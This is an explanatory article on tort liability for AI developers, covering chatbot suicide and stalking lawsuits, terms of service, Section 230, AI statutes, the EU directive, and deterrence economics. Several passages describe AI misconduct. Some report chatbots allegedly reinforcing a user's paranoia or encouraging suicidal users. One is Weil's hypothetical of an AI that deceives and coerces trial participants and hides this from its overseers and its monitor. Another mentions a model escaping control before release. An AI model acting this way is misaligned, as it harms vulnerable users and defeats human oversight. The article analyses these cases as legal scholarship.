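Even when harm is visible, most of the people harmed may not sue. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them may have received good advice or been no worse off for using ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure the number of possible claims. But relatives who never see the messages have no reason to connect a death with a chatbot, and someone whose delusions a chatbot encouraged may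 be the last to recognize it.

Causation is the hardest element to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the death. Many now allow a claim if the suicide was foreseeable or if the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse. OpenAI can point to an earlier illness, trouble at home or school, and the times the chatbot recommended a helpline. Ideally, a family would show that a different design would have changed the conversation. That may require running the same messages through the version of the model that the person used, which only the developer may still have.

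When a user attacks someone else, a survivor or a victim's relative must also show that the developer should have foreseen its customer's crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack. Foreseeability is easier to prove once a company has a specific warning. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, but plaintiffs can argue that flagged conversations put it in a similar position.

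Since January 2026, California has not allowed a company that developed, modified or used an AI system to defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that its system caused it.

Many suits over algorithms fail at the complaint stage, and conversation logs help a plaintiff write a plausible complaint. Sometimes only OpenAI has the logs. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoia, and lawyers for her estate say that OpenAI refused to give them his full chat history. An anonymous woman also sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who she says used ChatGPT while stalking her. A judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked,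 Judge Says*. She had asked for emergency protection, and judges don't often act so quickly.

To prove a design defect or negligence, the families need not only logs but also OpenAI's safety tests, its records of flagged messages, and documents showing why it chose one design over another. They can seek these in discovery, and the judge overseeing the coordinated suits can settle a dispute over access once for all the suits.

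Suing over a death makes much more financial sense than bringing a $1,000 privacy claim. A jury can award millions of dollars, so a lawyer working for a share of the award can afford experts, especially if dozens of families share them. Smaller losses remain uneconomic to sue over. The states' complaints mention bad tax advice, for example, but someone who paid a $900 tax penalty because of a chatbot's mistake would have great difficulty finding a lawyer.

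### What the terms of service allow

The companies use their consumer terms to try to limit where users can sue and how much they can recover. The table is based on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Private arbitration, with an exception for small claims court | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
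| Ban on class actions | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on damages | The greater of $100 or 12 months' payments | The greater of $100 or six months' payments | The greater of $200 or 12 months' payments |
| Limit for a free user | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Limit for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 | $240 |
| Users under 18 | Allowed from 13 with a parent's permission | Not allowed | Parent's permission needed below the age for managing an account |

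Users can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups the claims in batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Batching removes most of the fee pressure that made mass arbitration work against DoorDash. Anthropic asks individual users to cover its losses from claims arising from their use of its services, while OpenAI and Google ask this only of businesses. Google's service-specific terms override its general ones.

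The limits on damages do not block every claim. All three companies apply them only as far as the law allows, and California law governs all three contracts. California does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or willful injury, and the state's supreme court confirmed in 2025 that this rule also covers clauses that cap damages. California courts have also refused since the 1960s to let sellers disclaim strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer. A family with a product liability claim therefore has a good argument against a $100 limit if the chatbot counts as a product. The limits are more likely to hold against someone whose AI agent deleted files or booked the wrong flight.

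Arbitration is the more serious obstacle for adult users, because federal law makes these clauses hard to avoid. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases who survived, and who say that ChatGPT fed their delusions, are the kind of people OpenAI's clause covers. Many others injured by a chatbot have a way around it:

- **Children.** California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can do it for them. The Raines could use this rule against any term that Adam accepted.
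- **Relatives.** A wrongful death claim in California belongs to the family, who generally are not bound by an arbitration clause that only the dead person accepted. Any claim for what the person suffered before death passes to the estate, and an adult's clause can cover it.
- **People without an account.** OpenAI and Google treat use of their services as agreement, and Google applies this even to people who have not signed in. A court would ask whether the person had clear notice of the terms, the point on which Barnes & Noble lost.
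- **People who never used the service.** They have agreed to nothing, so the terms do not stop claims by Adams's estate or the woman who says a ChatGPT user stalked her.

Women whose faces appear in sexual images made by Grok are suing its developer, Elon Musk's xAI, in a proposed class action. A federal judge in California refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, although the users lost their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

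The Soelberg case shows how one event can produce two kinds of plaintiff. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI in state court over her killing, and his own estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. The federal judge refused in April 2026 to wait for the state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both estates make similar claims, but only Soelberg's has to deal with the terms of use he accepted.

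### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the post's author, but generally not Facebook. Section 230 gives a company no immunity for content that it is responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing.

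On a plain reading, a chatbot's answer fails that condition. The user supplies a prompt, but the model composes the reply, and the company trained the model and chose how it behaves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations.

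The opposite argument is that a model only rearranges other people's writing at the user's request. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from websites, and websites that give every user the same neutral tools. This argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but weaker when it writes a new message to a particular teenager, because no other person provided that message. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to a website that had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and a chatbot that writes a message encouraging suicide seems to contribute at least that much.

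Plaintiffs can also avoid the Section 230 question by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a speeding car sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim was about the company's own product. The families' claims about age checks, memory features and flattering replies take the same approach.

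No federal appeals court has decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composes. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, but OpenAI has listed it among its defenses in *Raine*. A 2023 Senate bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 immunity did not pass.

Developers would not automatically be liable if they lost Section 230 immunity. In response to a journalist, ChatGPT generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without relying on Section 230. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not lost anything.

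### Laws written for AI

Legislators have started to write rules for frontier AI developers. Their main safety laws leave enforcement to the state, but a narrower California law on companion chatbots lets injured people sue.

| Law | Status | Main duties | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The largest developers must publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents | The attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation |
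| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | The attorney general, for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and extra protections for minors | Anyone the violation injures, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees |
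| Federal AI LEAD Act | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Developers would owe product liability duties for AI systems | Injured people and attorneys general |

The only individuals SB 53 allows to sue are employees who work on catastrophic risks and whose company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The law gives injured members of the public no claim, even if a developer ignores its own safety framework. The framework could still help a plaintiff in an ordinary suit, because a company that published a precaution and then skipped it would struggle to call the precaution unreasonable. The incident reports that developers send to the state are exempt from public records requests, so victims would have to request them in pretrial discovery.

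SB 243 has several of the features that made BIPA usable: a fixed minimum for damages, fee-shifting and duties whose breach is easy to check. Anyone can test whether a chatbot offers a helpline to a user who mentions suicide. But a plaintiff must have been injured by the violation, so people probably can't sue over the violation alone, as they can in Illinois. The $1,000 minimum matters most for distress that falls short of a death or serious illness.

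The scope of SB 243 is also uncertain. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Character.AI plainly fits. ChatGPT has memory and a conversational manner, and many people use it for company, but OpenAI could argue that it is a general-purpose tool. The law does not apply to conversations before 2026, so neither Garcia nor the Raines could have sued under it.

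Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product by defining AI systems as products. It would also bar contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability, and would let states pass stronger protections. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

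Federal efforts to limit state AI laws have received more attention. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a legislative proposal to override them except on child safety. SB 53 and SB 243 remain in force unless a court blocks them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI development and to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

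Congress has not enacted such an override. If it did, the effect on injured people would depend on the wording. A law that displaced only AI-specific rules would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act, under which the public cannot sue anyway. A law that protected developers from liability for their users' conduct could end claims like the one over the Florida State shooting but still allow suits such as *Raine*, where the person harmed was the user.

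### The European alternative

The European Union has answered several of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. EU countries have to adopt matching national laws by that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, without proving that the company was careless.

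The directive also lets a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible ask a court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. In a case like Adam Raine's, the parents could ask a court to presume causation, which an American jury might require them to prove in full.

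Contracts cannot exclude or limit this liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect. The directive sets no maximum of its own, and approved consumer groups can bring collective actions under it.

Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, unless a country removes this defense. It may appeal to developers whose models behave in ways no one predicted. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, under which it was unclear whether software counted as a product, though a substantial update to a model can bring it under the new rules.

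The EU's Product Liability Directive covers injuries and damaged property, so it does not help someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased model. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

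## Could liability deter frontier developers from taking large risks?

The families suing over chatbot deaths want compensation, while economists who study liability are more interested in how the prospect of paying changes what companies do before any harm occurs. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a financial reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Developers can expect to pay for much less, because small harms often never lead to a successful claim and the damages for the largest could exceed everything the company owns.

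### What a developer expects to pay

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard theory. A company spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays h after every accident, so its expected costs are the same sum and it chooses that level of care without being told to. A negligence rule gives the same result if courts set the standard of care correctly, because meeting the standard costs the company less than falling short and paying for accidents.

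Both results assume that the company pays for every accident. In practice a claim can fail at several points, so the expected payment for a harm is closer to this:

Expected payment = harm × chance that someone discovers it × chance of a suit × chance that a court holds the company liable × share of the damages it pays

Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm, and the other four numbers are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The company expects to pay $4 million, so it would lose money by spending $10 million on a safeguard that prevented all of the harm. Nobody has measured these chances for AI, so the numbers only illustrate how the parts combine.

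| Stage | Starting value | Possible improvement | Expected payment after that change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers the harm and its cause | 0.5 | Mandatory notices raise it to 1 | $8 million |
| A victim sues | 0.2 | Fee-shifting and class actions raise it to 0.6 | $12 million |
| A court holds the company liable | 0.5 | Access to test records raises it to 0.9 | $7.2 million |
| The company pays | 0.8 | Compulsory insurance raises it to 1 | $5 million |

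All four changes together would raise the expected payment to $54 million. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, raising three of them does little if the fourth stays close to zero. The weak point is probably discovery in the case of a biased hiring score that applicants never see, and more likely proof of causation in the case of a death after months of saved conversations.

Shavell describes a case in which a precaution costing one hundredth of the harm would prevent it, but victims don't sue because a suit would cost more than the harm, so the company has no reason to take the precaution. A $1,000 privacy claim that costs $23,000 to litigate fits this description unless the loser pays the legal fees. At Shavell's ratio, the company would save $10 by skipping a precaution that would prevent a $1,000 loss to someone else.

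Under the same theory, victims can also bring too many suits. If extra care would not have prevented the harm, a suit deters nothing, but under strict liability the victim still gains by bringing it. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

### Raising damages to make up for missed cases

Courts could award higher damages in the cases that succeed. If a company would otherwise pay for only a fraction q of the harm h it causes, damages of h/q restore its full incentive to prevent that harm. In the example q is 0.04, so full deterrence needs damages of 25 times the harm, or $2.5 billion. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

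American courts, however, usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are weak evidence of how likely a defendant was to escape liability. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The $2.5 billion in the example would consist of $100 million in compensation and 24 times as much in punitive damages. Calandrillo (2010) argues that this ceiling makes no economic sense and that the Court should abolish it.

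Larger damages also make it more profitable to hide a harm. Suppose the company can cut the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.4 by keeping poor records. This saves it $800,000 with ordinary damages and $20 million with damages of $2.5 billion. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, considers this kind of incentive especially dangerous for AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the public relies on developers to discover what their models might do. Ramakrishnan thinks that any duty to compensate victims will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing harms to some degree.

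Punitive awards may also fail to punish the people responsible. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company's shareholders and customers often bear the cost, while the employees who made the decision escape further punishment.

### Liability or regulation?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation. The table applies them to frontier AI.

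| Ground | Liability works better when | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than regulators | Developers know far more about their models, but nobody understands some of the gravest risks well |
| Ability to pay | The company can cover the harm | It usually can for individual injuries, but not for a catastrophe |
| Chance of a suit | Victims notice the harm and can trace it | Likely after a death with saved conversations, unlikely after hidden bias |
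| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, since courts act only after one | An advantage for liability, although each suit over a model is expensive |

An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows how the first three interact. A regulator that cannot tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits the average company, so the safest companies do too much and the most dangerous do too little. Liability makes each company respond to its own risk, but only in part. The company minimizes x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and its assets), where q is now the chance of a suit, instead of x + p(x)h.

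Regulation alone works better than liability alone if the chance of a suit is low enough, companies' assets are small enough, or companies pose similar risks. Using both is often best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the most dangerous companies will exceed it to avoid damages. But if the prospect of damages is too weak, liability won't lead any company to do more than the standard requires.

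Frontier AI has some of the features that favor regulation in this model. A handful of companies build broadly similar systems, so one standard would fit them better than it would fit thousands of landlords and employers. However, the regulator in the model knows the average risk, and a real regulator may not know the average risk of a new generation of AI.

### A loss larger than the company

Unlike many algorithmic harms, a catastrophe would be obvious to everyone, and someone would almost certainly sue if courts were still working. Deterrence would be limited mainly by the share of the damages the company could pay.

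Suppose a developer with a stock market value of $1.75 trillion causes $10 trillion in losses. If victims could collect the company's full value, they would receive 17.5 cents for each dollar they lost. They would probably get much less, because the share price depends on future profits that a catastrophe could destroy.

Suppose a developer of this size can spend $3 billion on a safeguard that cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The table ignores legal costs and assumes a court would consider the developer careful if it bought the safeguard and careless otherwise.

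| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | $20 billion | $13 billion |
| Cost to the developer under strict liability | $3.5 billion | $4.75 billion |
| Cost to the developer under negligence | $3.5 billion | $3 billion |

Society gains $7 billion from the safeguard, but under strict liability the developer loses $1.25 billion by buying it. Under negligence the developer gains, because taking proper care removes its liability. This is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence. But if the safeguard cost $4 billion, the developer would refuse it under either rule, even though society would still gain $6 billion.

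A developer would also have no financial reason to reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, since either sum would bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this point in Noema.

Liability may deter a company less after a first disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a company that knows it will probably lose a ruinous suit but has several years before judgment. It may "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the additional victims bear the loss, since the company was already going bankrupt. Executives also risk their own wealth and reputations, which would restrain some of them.

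### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the failure suggests that something far worse could have happened. Weil thinks this could make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe occurs.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system monitoring it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

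Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss and CT is the total compensable loss, so the first ratio is 1%. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the company takes precautions against this kind of injury, and EA is its average across all the injuries. If the injuries are all alike, the second ratio is 1 and S is $20 million.

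This formula partly answers an objection that commenters raised on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research. They worried that companies would suppress the warning signs and leave the danger in place. If the developer in the example prevented half the injuries without making a catastrophe less likely, the 50 participants still injured would receive $40 million each, and the total would still be $2 billion. But if it prevented every visible injury, it would owe nothing, so preventing the last one could save it $2 billion.

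The award also has to allow for the chance that no near miss occurs. If only one deployment in ten produced a near miss, an award of $2 billion would add $200 million to the expected cost of deploying the system. Weil defines CT as expected harm, which would correct for this by raising the award to $20 billion. But he then suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at $2 billion.

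The 0.2% is the hardest number to estimate. Weil replies that every policy against catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. But a regulator can require a test without putting an exact probability on disaster, while a jury that chose 2% instead of 0.2% would raise the award from $2 billion to $20 billion. Relying on knowledge of the failure also conflicts with Weil's own method, which asks jurors to estimate the risk as it appeared at deployment and not to raise it because an accident followed. He suggests that model evaluations could be used to estimate whether a system is capable of causing a catastrophe by each route, and how likely it is to do so.

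Constitutional law is another barrier. The punitive damages in the example are 200 times the compensation. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. That reasoning supports Weil's argument, but the potential victim in that case was the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not this constitutional limit.

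Weil accepts that his plan works badly if developers do not expect near misses. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no earlier lawsuit. Tort law also cannot reach some of the effects of competition. In his example, Meta releases a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI rushes out its next system in response, and that system injures someone, but no court would hold Meta liable.

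A formal model by Chen et al. supports part of the proposal. In the model, charging companies more than the actual harm in ordinary AI accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off. But for research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result, and regulation can do better.

### Strict liability or negligence?

An article in Lawfare by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explains that developers already owe a general duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, including people who have never used their products. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, extends the analysis to harm that other people inflict with a model. It warns that skipping the industry's leading safety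 practices could greatly increase a developer's exposure to liability.

Weil wants strict liability because carelessness is hard to prove when nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe. The plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count declining to build the system as one. Companies are already liable for harm caused by some activities, such as blasting, however careful they were. Courts or legislatures could treat advanced AI the same way.

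Ramakrishnan objects that developers capture only part of their models' benefits. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold models that were useful on balance. An openly released model that finds software flaws, for example, might help defenders more than attackers. It is also unclear which capabilities would count as abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help probably would, but finding mistakes in simple code is a weaker form of the same skill.

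His alternative keeps the negligence standard but makes negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness, which is hard because many specialists have worked for the companies or depend on them for access.

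Weil replies that governments can subsidize the benefits of AI directly, and that negligence gives developers little reason to invent new precautions because courts ask only whether they used established ones. Shavell's theory supports the second point, because courts applying a negligence standard usually judge how carefully a company acted and have trouble judging whether it did enough research or should have done less of the activity. Strict liability therefore has an advantage for harms a developer can pay for, but the safeguard example shows how negligence can work better when the developer cannot pay.

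### Who would insure the risk?

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to set aside enough money, could not deploy the model. This would put a price on the risk immediately and give a more cautious company a say in whether to deploy the model.

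Insurance protects the public only if the insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones. Shavell explains that if it can, lower premiums give customers a reason to be careful. If it cannot, full coverage removes that reason, so insurers usually sell partial coverage. Care is difficult to judge in AI because insurers have few past losses to learn from, and developers understand their models better than insurers do.

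Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusion. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI, but insurers that hesitate to cover a company's chatbot are unlikely to offer the chatbot's developer unlimited coverage.

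Compulsory insurance would also fit badly with Weil's proposed punitive damages. California, where several leading developers are based, does not let companies insure against punitive awards. Unless legislators changed that rule too, insurers could not cover the part of the damages that represents catastrophic risk.

American property and casualty insurers also hold only about $1 trillion in total to absorb unexpected losses, a tenth of the damage in the hypothetical catastrophe. Like a developer, an insurer has no financial reason to care how far a loss exceeds the amount that would bankrupt it, and the policy limit usually caps what it owes anyway.

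### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because an accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to arrange coverage up to that limit. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about losses above that.

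The shared layer gives each owner a reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. A similar pool for AI developers would be small compared with the possible loss. If six developers each promised $50 billion, victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe would receive 3% of what they lost.

Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense if the main purpose is to guarantee some compensation, but that it relieves the developer of the extreme risk it most needs to consider. Also, nuclear regulators know how to keep a plant safe, but nobody can write rules that would ensure the safety of an arbitrarily capable AI system.

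Unlimited liability does not solve the problem either, as Japan's experience shows. Japanese law put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet Tokyo Electric Power had not protected its Fukushima plant against a tsunami as large as the one that struck in 2011. The company could not compensate the victims on its own, so the government financed the compensation and took a controlling stake. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, far more than they could have paid, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2025.

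### Which lessons from privacy law apply?

Plaintiffs with physical injuries avoid several obstacles that privacy plaintiffs face, such as establishing standing and finding a lawyer when the likely award is too small to pay for one. The concern about the size of awards also differs, since White Castle feared a $17 billion bill for fingerprint scans that cost its workers no money, whereas the worry about an AI catastrophe is that the developer would pay too little.

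Plaintiffs suing frontier developers would also have difficulty getting evidence. A magistrate judge let Workday keep its bias tests secret because its lawyers had directed them. A frontier developer could have its lawyers direct tests of dangerous capabilities for the same reason, which would worsen the problem of hidden risks that Ramakrishnan raises. If companies expect plaintiffs to read their safety research, they may also do less of it or write less down.

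Privacy plaintiffs also concentrated on violations that were easy to prove, such as those involving fingerprint clocks and website trackers. Suits over AI may likewise push developers to fix failures that a jury can see in a transcript. Better responses to suicidal users would be a gain, but they would not necessarily make a model less useful to someone planning a biological attack. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary injuries may do little about catastrophic risk.

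The Illinois and California legislatures changed the rules after businesses became alarmed at how much they might owe. A government facing the collapse of a major AI company would have a stronger reason to limit the company's liability or rescue it, so developers might not expect to pay even the damages they could afford. Inability to pay has already affected one algorithmic case, in which Clearview AI had so little money that it offered its victims a stake in the company.

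The publicity from a lawsuit may deter developers more than the damages. Ramakrishnan cites studies of other industries in which damage to a company's reputation deterred misconduct more than the money it lost in court, and research showing that private suits helped start car recalls. During litigation, before anyone had won damages, Clearview promised to drop private customers. But publicity depends on plaintiffs finding and releasing information, and companies often settle before that happens.

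### Licenses, audits and incident reports

Government rules can apply before a loss occurs, so they do not depend on whether a developer could pay for it. Ramakrishnan concludes that frontier AI needs such rules because no change to tort law will fully remove developers' incentive to avoid looking for danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a model could escape control or be stolen during development, before release. Product liability may not apply at that stage, since the company has not yet sold anything.

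| Measure | When it applies | Evidence it could create for a suit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Before training or release | Test results and safety claims the developer submitted | Officials have to judge risks that developers themselves may not understand |
| Independent audit | At intervals during development and use | Warnings the developer received and what it did about them | Auditors may depend on the developer for access |
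| Incident report | After a failure, ideally a minor one | The date on which the developer knew of a problem | The developer usually decides what to report |

A license is the only one of the three that can stop a model from reaching the public, so it is the best response to losses too large for anyone to compensate. It also does the most harm if officials set the standard badly. Weil argues that regulators would fall behind the technology and that rules based on established practices would not push companies to discover better ones. Keeping liability alongside the license would preserve some of that incentive, because American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care rather than a complete defense, unless legislators decide otherwise.

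Audits do not require officials to decide what is safe, but they need auditors who can criticize a developer without losing access. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the groups that test frontier models, and that these groups rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes a stricter approach in banking, where nonbinding Federal Reserve guidance recommended testing by independent staff with enough influence to force changes, and detailed records of design choices, data and assumptions. Such records would also help a plaintiff prove what a company knew.

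Incident reports could reveal the near misses on which Weil's plan depends, but a company that might owe $2 billion after reporting a minor failure has a strong reason not to report it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that injured someone and either had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or had not hired credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes could adequately offset the perverse incentives that liability itself creates for developers.

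Aviation relies more on protecting people who report. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty. Congress also bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, though they can still seek the underlying facts from the airline. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's report of a near miss while letting injured people demand the conversation logs and test records behind it.
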